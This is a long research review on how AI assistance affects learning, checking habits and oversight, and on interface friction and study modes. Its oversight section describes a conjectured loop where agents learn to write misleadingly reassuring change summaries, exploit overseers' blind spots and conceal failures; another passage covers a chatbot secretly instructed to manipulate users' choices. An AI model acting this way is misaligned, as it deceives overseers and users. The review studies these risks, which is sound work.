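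The preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* contains the detailed results. Each AI group's score below is the average for pupils without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's tool, adjusted for earlier grades and differences between teachers and graders.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
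| Tutor giving hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam than pupils without AI. The 17% is relative to the exam scores of pupils without AI and amounts to 5.4 marks out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is close to the loss in the second fraction experiment. Pupils with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked. Neither AI group recognised how little the help had done for its exam results.

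The ordinary chatbot was also often wrong, giving the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times. Its reasoning mistakes didn't seem to carry over to the matching exam questions, though they would have if pupils had learned from its explanations. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning mistakes did, even though the slips should have been easier for pupils to spot. Bastani and colleagues infer that many pupils were copying answers without working through them. The pupils' most common message was a request for the answer, which supports this inference.

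Unlike the chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, so the experiment can't show how much the hints alone contributed. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered, and companies now offer study modes based on a similar idea. The tutor avoided harm, but its pupils did no better in the exam than those who had used books, despite much better practice scores.

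Two smaller studies of university courses also give reason for caution about how much tutoring helps. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that access to an AI tutor in a course on mathematical proofs raised homework scores but not exam scores. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who used AI with guidance averaged about 70% in the final exam, compared with 56% for both those who used it freely and those without it, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

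### When learners gain from AI

AI access can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students could use AI in half of the laboratory rooms. In a test immediately afterwards, without AI, students from those rooms scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote clearer and more relevant essays, again without AI.

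The AI replaced a different part of the work here than in the programming and mathematics studies, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The test was about the topic, and the students used AI most often to have it explained. AI also did some of the drafting, which gave them more time to study the tested material. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. In the Turkish classrooms, by contrast, pupils could have the chatbot solve problems just like those in the exam.

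Chess computers fit the same explanation. Yao cites research in which training with them raised players' ratings, mostly among weaker players. The computer acts as the opponent, so players still have to think of their own moves. A player who asked the computer for every move would presumably learn much less.

Contractor and Reyes also found that gains lasted among students who mainly used AI to explain things. Students who had AI write for them produced better first essays, but the improvement disappeared once they had to write alone. As in the fraction experiment, students chose how to use AI, so this doesn't show that explanations caused the lasting gains. More students with access to AI than without it broke the rules on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most a modest share of the gain.

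A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota also surprised the researchers who ran it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early, to draw rules together from legal materials, did better later when they worked without it. But according to the site Midwest Frontier AI, the comparison group used AI at the end to edit their work, so the trial mainly compared early use with late use.

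Longer school trials have also had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes summarise one in which 759 Nigerian secondary school pupils either practised English with a chatbot or had no AI. Those with the chatbot gained 0.24 standard deviations on a test they took without AI, and also did better in the school's regular exam. But teachers guided the sessions, so the gains may not be due to the chatbot alone. In two Chinese experiments, pupils had AI feedback on their physics homework for five weeks, and the effects on an exam they took without AI were small and could have been due to chance.

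So what the junior colleague learns depends on how he uses the agent. He might learn a great deal about payments by asking it questions while he repairs the service himself. He is less likely to learn debugging if the agent does all of it, even if it explains the result clearly.

### What minutes can't show about years

Most of the experiments that found harm tested people within minutes of using AI. Shen and Tamkin measured what engineers remembered right after one task, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found last for hours or days. The Bjorks' distinction implies that people who do well on an immediate test may soon forget, while people who do poorly may remember more later. The gap between the AI users and the others could therefore grow or shrink over the following week.

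The losses from single sessions can't simply be added together. If one session with AI lowers a learner's test score by a fifth of a standard deviation, 100 sessions won't lower it by 20. The learner might meet the same kind of problem again and solve it alone, or a teacher might notice the gap and fill it. Learners could also get better at using AI. In the Turkish classrooms, pupils with the tutor asked more useful questions as the sessions went on. But someone who misses the basics may be unable to follow anything that builds on them, which would widen the gap. A 15-minute experiment is too short to show which of these will happen.

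Two widely cited studies don't fill the gap. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, on 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Less mental activity is to be expected when a tool does part of the writing, and it doesn't show that the writers had lost an ability. Liu and colleagues also criticise the study's small sample. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking. Liu and colleagues point out that such evidence is only correlational, so people who dislike hard thinking may simply use AI more.

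*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions from ordinary practice on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that pupils could easily give to AI with those they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time pupils spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study did not assign pupils to use AI, so this conclusion depends on whether the comparisons rule out other changes over the same years as the cause.

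Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't observe their use of AI, so he inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed more of these signs improved less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the signs went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. This held only for users he couldn't link to two elite contests that forbid AI. Among recent entrants who had reached one of those contests, a stronger shift towards the signs tended to go with better team results.

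One explanation is that the contests select people who used AI to support their practice and screen out those who used it to avoid practising. The data can't confirm this, since becoming a better programmer may also lead people to solve more problems at the first attempt. But the loss among ordinary users was modest, which seems inconsistent with the idea that years of using AI multiply the loss from a single session.

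Evidence from workplaces is also mixed. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave AI to patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had been given it outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers who had been given it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. In a study of a call centre, when an AI assistant broke down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, though answering customers may be easier to learn that way than drafting a patent.

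### Junior work and future experts

Beginners need chances to practise as well as the will to use them. Companies used to give junior programmers small repairs and simple scripts, partly because mistakes in them usually did little harm. AI can now do much of this work, so an employer might hire fewer juniors, or hire just as many but have them approve an AI agent's work. Either way, fewer people would get the practice that once turned beginners into experts.

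*Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how an experienced lawyer can notice that an AI's draft has missed an important case because she has made the same mistake and been corrected. A new lawyer who only reviews drafts hasn't had that experience, so she lacks the judgement that reviewing requires. If AI improves the work of the weakest lawyers most, it may hide this lack of judgement until they have to work without AI or train someone else.

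Surgical trainees lost practice in a similar way before generative AI. Yao cites Beane's research on surgical robots, which put the expert at the controls and left trainees with less to do. The usual ways of learning surgery stopped working well, although some trainees made up for this by finding other ways to practise. So beginners can lose the work that taught them even when they keep their jobs.

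The shortage of experts is still a projection. Suppose a company has 100 senior programmers, five of whom retire each year. It takes eight years to train a senior, and half of the juniors leave before then, so the company must hire ten juniors a year to replace its retirees. If AI leads it to hire only four, it still has 100 seniors for the first eight years, because juniors already in training replace those who retire. After that, it gains two seniors a year and loses five, which leaves it with 70 seniors 18 years after the cut. Once managers notice the shortage, training replacements takes another eight years.

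Each firm also has a reason to let others pay for the training. A firm that gives juniors slow work so that they learn pays for it immediately, and a competitor can then hire them away. Firms could therefore all want more experts to exist in ten years and still be unwilling to train enough of them.

This argument depends on assumptions that short experiments can't test. If AI agents become reliable enough, a company might need only 50 seniors and have no shortage. It might also find faster ways to train people, such as giving juniors old faults to repair before showing them the agent's solution. If juniors learned mainly by studying good work, an agent that explained its repairs could shorten the eight years. The experiments show that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but they don't show that companies will fail to respond when they notice.

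*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, recruited mostly through personal contacts. They decided whether to use AI mainly based on whether they could check the result. One engineer said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." The paper describes a paradox in which AI makes learning shallower just as employers start to ask for the critical judgement that comes from deeper learning. Because the study had so few interviews and no tests of skill, this is more a hypothesis about the profession than a measured effect.

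A beginner who followed the engineer's rule would avoid much of the danger, because he would learn each kind of task before handing it to AI. But Bastos and Ribeiro note that some teams already set deadlines expecting people to use AI, which leaves beginners less time to learn first. The junior colleague could also believe he was following the rule when he wasn't. After reading 20 of the agent's repairs, he might feel that he knew how to fix a double refund, even though he had never had to find the cause of one.

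## How people stop checking and misjudge their own ability

A person can also have a skill and not use it. Suppose the senior programmer tests herself on ten old changes that she knows contain faults, and finds eight of the faults. The next morning, she reviews 40 sound changes and then approves one with a similar fault in half a minute. More practice at finding faults would not have helped, because she didn't look for one. In the signal detection model, her d′ has not fallen, but she has become more reluctant to object or has stopped forming an impression.

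### Why people check less

She may stop checking without ever deciding to be careless. Suppose one in 50 of the agent's changes has a fault and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking every change then takes 500 minutes per fault. If the agent improves until only one change in 500 has a fault, that rises to 5,000 minutes, or more than 80 hours. Each check takes up her time now, whereas a fault she lets through may surface weeks later on someone else's shift. Her experience therefore leads her to believe that checking is a waste of time, even if a single missed fault would cost the company far more than 80 hours of her work.

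The resulting automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the programmer leaves a log unopened because the agent reported no errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. People also agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own, according to research on anchoring cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

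People usually start checking when something feels difficult or doesn't fit. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken these signals, especially for novices. Fluency can also make people misjudge their own understanding. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 2005 study in which Koriat and Bjork found that people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent. If the programmer follows every sentence of a clear account of a repair, she may conclude that she understands the repair but still be unable to say what would happen if the bank replied twice.

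### When the assistant is secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people check an AI's answers by giving them an assistant that was sometimes wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant tried seven problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

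In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. The third experiment repeated this online and offered some participants rewards and feedback. The table shows the share of problems people solved.

| Experiment and condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
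|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14 (15 in Shaw and Nave's summary) when it was wrong. People opened the chat for just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

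The 80% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, since many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy gives a better estimate. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of the problems it got wrong. If it affected accuracy only when people consulted it, the overall fall of 14 percentage points implies a fall of about 27 points in those cases. So the chatbot replaced a right answer with a wrong one in roughly a quarter of them.

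People with the chatbot also rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who had received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each answer and were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Their confidence still predicted accuracy to some extent, since a rating 10 points higher was associated with 22% higher odds of being correct.

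The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. Without AI, they solved 33%, compared with 47% for people without a time limit. Hurried people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, so correct advice more than made up for the lack of time. They followed wrong advice slightly less often than people without the limit (72% of the time, against 75%), but when they rejected it, they were more likely to end up with another wrong answer. Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as an error, which explains part of their lower accuracy.

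In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Because the same people got both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

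This group also provides the best evidence that people didn't use an ability they had. They solved 64% of the problems on their own but only 45.5% when the assistant was wrong. This 19-point gap is larger than the 12-point gap in the group without rewards or feedback. However, the figures without AI come from only one problem per person. Rewards and feedback improved people's reasoning with and without the assistant, but wrong advice still led them to miss many problems they could have solved.

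### A third system of thought, or ordinary trust

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning that AI does. They argue that it can replace the other two, as happens in cognitive surrender.

A simpler explanation is that people trust a source that is usually right. ChatGPT probably solves most puzzles of this kind correctly in ordinary use, and the participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with it. Even in the first experiment, where the assistant was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people working alone. If they had used it the same way regardless of its accuracy, they would have outscored people working alone as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. Their high confidence also makes sense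 if they believed they were copying from a good source.

Shaw and Nave designed the feedback partly to separate these explanations. If people defer to the AI because they think it is accurate, learning of its mistakes should make them defer less. It did, but they still deferred a good deal. But a few mistakes are weak evidence against long experience. Suppose someone remembers 20 puzzles, of which ChatGPT solved 19, and then sees it get three right and three wrong. Its record is now 22 out of 26, or 85%, still well above the 64% that people managed alone, so a sensible person could keep following it.

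Some of these answers are very easy to check, so sensible trust doesn't fully explain why people accept them. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Someone who wants the reward and has time to spare should do that sum even if she trusts the assistant. Across the three experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to go along with wrong answers. They may have checked more, but they also had less reason to defer if their own answers were better.

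Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender also doesn't match their definition. The definition concerns scrutiny, but they count a person as having surrendered whenever she consults the assistant and follows its wrong answer. This happened in 73% of the cases where people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. The count includes anyone who worked through the problem, mistakenly arrived at 10 cents, and then saw the assistant give the same answer. Asking people for their own answer before they saw the AI's would have separated these cases.

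The experiments therefore show that people often adopt wrong answers they could have corrected, but they don't show that the mind has a third system. People might have behaved the same way with a printed answer key or a friend who was good at puzzles, and the experiments didn't test this. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", but it can still be a serious problem for oversight. Trusting the agent may be the best policy for most of the programmer's working day, but her employer pays her to review its work because it is sometimes wrong.

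### Overrating work done with AI

People who rely on a good source still need to know how well they are doing with it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once per problem. They scored about 13 on average, three points more than people who had tried the same problems without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had scored about 17.

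Without AI, the people who do worst on such tests usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, this pattern disappeared. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that this is because people judge their competence by the work they produce with AI. A novice can use AI to produce work that looks like an expert's, because the system supplies some of the competence. The quality of the work is then a poor guide to the novice's own ability.

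Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their own scores. This is a correlation, and confident people may simply rate their knowledge highly too. But it casts doubt on the idea that teaching people how AI works will be enough to make them judge their results well.

Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which included a group without AI and paid participants for judging their scores accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most users rarely sent more than one message per problem. Many pasted in the question and accepted the reply, which gave them little chance to notice a weak argument or a change of answer. The researchers have not yet tested whether longer exchanges would improve people's judgement.

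People often overrate themselves without AI too, so we can't attribute the whole four-point error to ChatGPT. The participants were also judging a score they had achieved with help, not what they could do alone. The junior colleague might correctly judge that he can fix a double refund with the agent but still overestimate his ability to fix one alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether using AI makes people overrate themselves on later tests. Pupils in the Turkish mathematics experiment didn't realise how little AI had helped them prepare for the exam. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants in every condition underestimated their final test scores on average. Those who had worked without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and those who had used AI without extra support by 0.53, though the differences between conditions could easily be due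 to chance. Whether AI makes people overconfident may depend on the task and on what they are asked to judge.

### What workers and students say about themselves

A half-hour experiment reveals little about people's habits, so some researchers ask people about their ordinary use of AI. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically about 59% of them. For example, a teacher asked for a picture about hand washing, noticed that it contained no soap dispensers, and rewrote her request.

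Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those more confident in their own ability were more likely to. They also generally said that thinking critically took less effort with AI. The reasons they gave for not thinking critically included not realising they needed to, having too little time and not knowing enough about the subject to improve the answer. Practice at the task would address only some of these problems.

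All of these results are self-reported. People who accept an answer without realising it needs checking may not remember skipping anything, and others may describe a quick glance as critical thinking. Even accurate reports wouldn't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less, because people may be confident in AI mainly on easy tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues asked about perceived effort and didn't test whether anyone's critical thinking had declined.

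In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, who rated their own trust in AI, use of it in coursework and thinking habits. Students who trusted AI more used it more (β = 0.64, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in trust went with a difference of 0.64 standard deviations in use). Heavier use went with less reflection on one's own understanding (β = −0.66), less critical thinking (β = −0.41) and a weaker need to understand why things work (β = −0.21).

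These associations are fairly large, but they come from self-reports in a survey that measured everything at one time. Choudhuri and colleagues state that their results show association, not causation. Students who dislike reflection might use AI more, and a hard course could change both students' AI use and their habits. The researchers suggest a cycle in which AI use weakens intellectual habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. Testing this would require following the same students for several terms. Previous experience with AI didn't seem to protect students, which is at least a reason not to assume that people will learn to use it carefully without help.

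### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that asks permission for every consequential step may ask dozens of times a day. After approving many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose skill and situation awareness.

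Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also affect the agent. Suppose the agent that stored card confirmations for ten minutes has to summarize its change. It could write that the checkout page is faster and all tests pass, or that the page is faster but will accept a blocked card for up to ten minutes. An alert programmer would question the second summary and might ask for more detail about the first, but a tired one would approve the first and send the second back. If the agent's developer treats each approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent will learn to write the first kind of summary, even if nobody intends this. Future programmers will then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals will provide the next round of training data.

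The evidence for the steps in this argument varies a great deal.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests make people approve with less attention | Some evidence, including self-reports from people who use coding agents |
| People lose skill when they stop doing the work | Good evidence from retention studies, less from people who work alongside AI |
| Overseers rely on signs such as fluent writing, citations or passed tests | Studies of chatbot users and experienced developers |
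| Users favour agreeable systems, even when these may weaken their judgement | Studies of flattering chatbots and users' ratings of conversations with Claude |
| Developers train agents on careless approvals | Conjecture; developers do train models on human feedback, but how much of it consists of careless approvals is unknown |
| This training makes agents' work easier to approve without thought | Conjecture, based partly on how training can produce flattery |
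| The changed agents weaken oversight further | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and it hasn't been established as an effect. They also describe a worse possibility, in which an agent learns which failures overseers rarely notice and shifts its mistakes towards them. Agents sometimes conceal failures, but to exploit a particular overseer's blind spots, an agent would also have to predict what she is unlikely to inspect.

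People adapted to search engines and could also adapt to agents, though this is harder. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, each change got less review mainly because there were so many more changes, and there was little sign that reviewers had become careless. A company could reduce that load by sending each reviewer fewer changes.

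The training part of the loop also depends on how developers train agents. A developer could reward an agent for code that still works a month later and ignore whether a programmer approved it within seconds. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI, and conclude that human feedback is becoming a less reliable way to correct models. But the same shift would reduce the influence of careless human approvals, though it could create a similar problem if the AI giving the feedback also prefers fluent summaries.

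"Oversight degrades the overseer" also combines effects that may have different causes. The programmer may be tired after approving 200 requests and alert again the next morning. Her habit of approving quickly could last longer, and might change only after a serious mistake. Her ability to write repairs fades because she has stopped writing them, and would fade just as much if she spent those hours in meetings. If she supervised the agent for two hours a day and programmed for the other six, she might still suffer from approval fatigue but keep most of her skill.

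## Friction built into AI interfaces

An employer who can't give the programmer six hours of programming a day could still change the screen where she approves the agent's work. She now sees a summary and a button. The screen could instead require her to write down what the change does before she sees the summary, or block approval until she has run a test. Researchers call steps like these *cognitive forcing functions*. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

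### Five designs

One design makes the user record her own answer before she sees the AI's. It is meant to reduce anchoring, in which a suggestion seen too early pulls her judgment toward it. When the programmer reviews the change that stores card confirmations, she marks it safe or unsafe and gives a reason before seeing the agent's assessment. If the two differ, she has a disagreement to explain. Mitchell and colleagues add that the record lets others examine her decisions later. The design fails when only the final answer counts, because she can type anything as her first answer to move on. It also takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save, and it doesn't suit people who couldn't produce an answer themselves.

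An interface can also hold back the AI's answer, either for a fixed time or until the user asks for it, to encourage users to think about the question first. During a 30-second wait, a user may form a guess to compare with the AI's answer. Showing the answer only on request also helps because people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. But users can spend the wait looking at their phones, and clicking for the answer can become the first thing they do on every task. Asking also depends on users recognizing when they need help, and someone who is sure of a wrong answer sees no need for it.

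Asking users what would change their minds is meant to counter cognitive surrender, as is another of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A good answer about the checkout page would be that the change is safe as long as a bank's confirmation stays true for ten minutes. After writing that, the programmer would probably notice that a confirmation doesn't always stay true that long. A poor answer, such as "I would change my mind if the tests failed", takes five seconds to write and could be given for any change. People may also respond by thinking up reasons for a decision they had already made.

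Giving hints instead of solutions is mainly meant to prevent never-skilling, because it leaves the learner some of the work that teaches the skill. The agent might tell the junior colleague to compare the times of the two refunds in the log, and then wait. He can get around this by asking for hints until they add up to the answer, or by opening another chatbot. Hints also fail if he can't take the next step, and they annoy someone who only wants the refund fixed.

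Experts can keep using their own judgement when a system describes a case without recommending what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 experiment, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI made their decisions biased too, but when the AI only flagged a risk of violence, they kept to their own unbiased judgement.

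The last design requires verification before a consequential step, to prevent mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer database. The agent stops until the user has checked something specific or chosen between alternatives. Approval fatigue sets in if too many steps count as consequential, but a narrow definition may miss the dangerous step. For example, a rule that stopped the agent only before deletions and payments would have let it store card confirmations for ten minutes without asking anyone.

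### The first experiment on AI advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

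Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation and, in one version, its confidence level when this was low. The three forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation, but only after the person had clicked to see them, made a first decision alone, or waited 30 seconds. Each participant used two designs in turn.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing |
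|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best complete swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove, the first choice. But people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, so forcing undid less than half of the damage from the AI's wrong advice. For the complete swap, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time with immediate explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which is best.

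Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures in the table imply that accuracy on the rest was about 72% with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise interprets the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect suggestions. In signal detection terms, forcing may have made people more willing to disagree with the AI without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

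If so, the value of forcing depends on how often the AI is wrong. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those figures held at other error rates, forcing would lower average accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. The 5-point loss is only a rough estimate, and forcing could still be worthwhile if following a bad suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a good one.

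Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but on average they didn't report significantly less trust in them or willingness to use them. The evidence for the trade-off is a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They may have disliked the effort, but catching the AI's mistakes would also give them a good reason to like it less.

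The researchers split participants in half by how much they said they enjoyed hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best complete swaps from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it more. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. But on the first choice the halves gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence for a wider gap is weak. The half who enjoyed hard thinking more liked forcing less than immediate explanations, while the others showed no significant preference.

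### Newer trials

Later experiments have tested forcing on longer and more realistic work, with less success. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final feedback on the AI's work, one group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

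No version reduced overreliance significantly compared with the control group. The paper's abstract recommends the question about assumptions, which did do better than the question about changing a step. But in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks, people given the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45). This contradicts the simple averages, in which they were the most accurate group, so the experiment only weakly supports any of the questions. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions did make participants look at steps they had skipped and return to the source documents, but evidently this doesn't always help people find more errors.

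*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested friction as a defence against manipulation. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to steer their choices, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. A second AI system monitored the conversation. Participants who got no help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. When the monitor displayed a plain warning as soon as it detected manipulation, the rate fell to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate wasn't detectably different from that with no help.

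*AI Watchdog* suggests that writing a reply may have used up the attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't measure attention. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the written reply. The choices also had no real consequences, and people might take more care with a hotel they had to pay for. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies.

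These trials undermine the assumption that making people work harder makes them judge better. They don't refute the 2021 result, because they used different tasks and asked people to do different things. In the 2021 experiment, one wrong ingredient was visible in a picture. A flawed plan for a 500-word draft is harder to spot, and making people stop and think doesn't teach them what a good plan contains.

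### Better decisions now and skills later

All three experiments measured what people decided while they had the AI, and none tested them without it weeks later, so they provide little evidence about whether friction preserves skills. A verification step may stop the programmer from deleting a database but teach her nothing about databases. Recording her own answer first may not improve today's decision if the agent is nearly always right, but it gives her practice because she does the task herself each time. A delay gives her practice only if she uses the time to think.

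The two purposes also call for friction in different places. An employer should put it where the agent is most likely to be wrong if the goal is better decisions, but where the programmer gets the most useful practice if the goal is to preserve skill, even on changes the agent handles perfectly. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, which did test pupils later without AI, the hint-giving tutor prevented a loss but produced no gain. Those pupils were still learning, so the result doesn't show what friction would do for an expert who already has the skill. To find out, researchers could randomly assign experienced reviewers to screens with or without friction and test them without AI a year later.

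Designers may also be able to keep people practising without slowing them down. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) compares an aircraft's autopilot with its heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows the pilot where the plane is heading. When the autopilot can't continue, it hands control to a pilot who may be out of practice. With the display, the pilot's hands stay on the controls, so a failure doesn't cause a sudden handover. Autor and Manyika think this maintains pilots' expertise, though they don't cite a test of it. A coding agent could work like the display by marking the lines that affect payments while the programmer writes the change.

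### Study modes

AI companies have added optional modes to their general chatbots that give hints. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks about a student's goals and level, guides her through a problem with questions and hints, and checks her understanding. Google introduced Guided Learning in Gemini the following month, with step-by-step questions, diagrams and quizzes. Anthropic launched a learning mode for Claude at universities in April 2025 and later offered it to everyone. It asks students how they would approach a problem before helping them. A version for Claude Code leaves small pieces of the program for the user to write, which would suit the junior colleague well.

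The trial of the Turkish tutor is only indirect evidence for these products. The tutor was given the solution to every problem, whereas a study mode has to handle whatever the student brings and may give a misleading hint. The pupils also couldn't turn the tutor into an ordinary chatbot, but a student can leave ChatGPT's study mode at any point. A fair test would let students switch the mode off, as they can at home, and then examine them without AI. Counting only those who stayed in the mode would mix its effect with the effect of their motivation to learn.

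An optional study mode may miss many of the people it could help most. An analysis of more than 100 studies, reported in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, most people with AI mainly asked it for answers. They later skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5%. If a study mode had been available and only the people who already wanted hints had switched it on, it would have changed almost nothing, even though a survey of its users would have shown good results.

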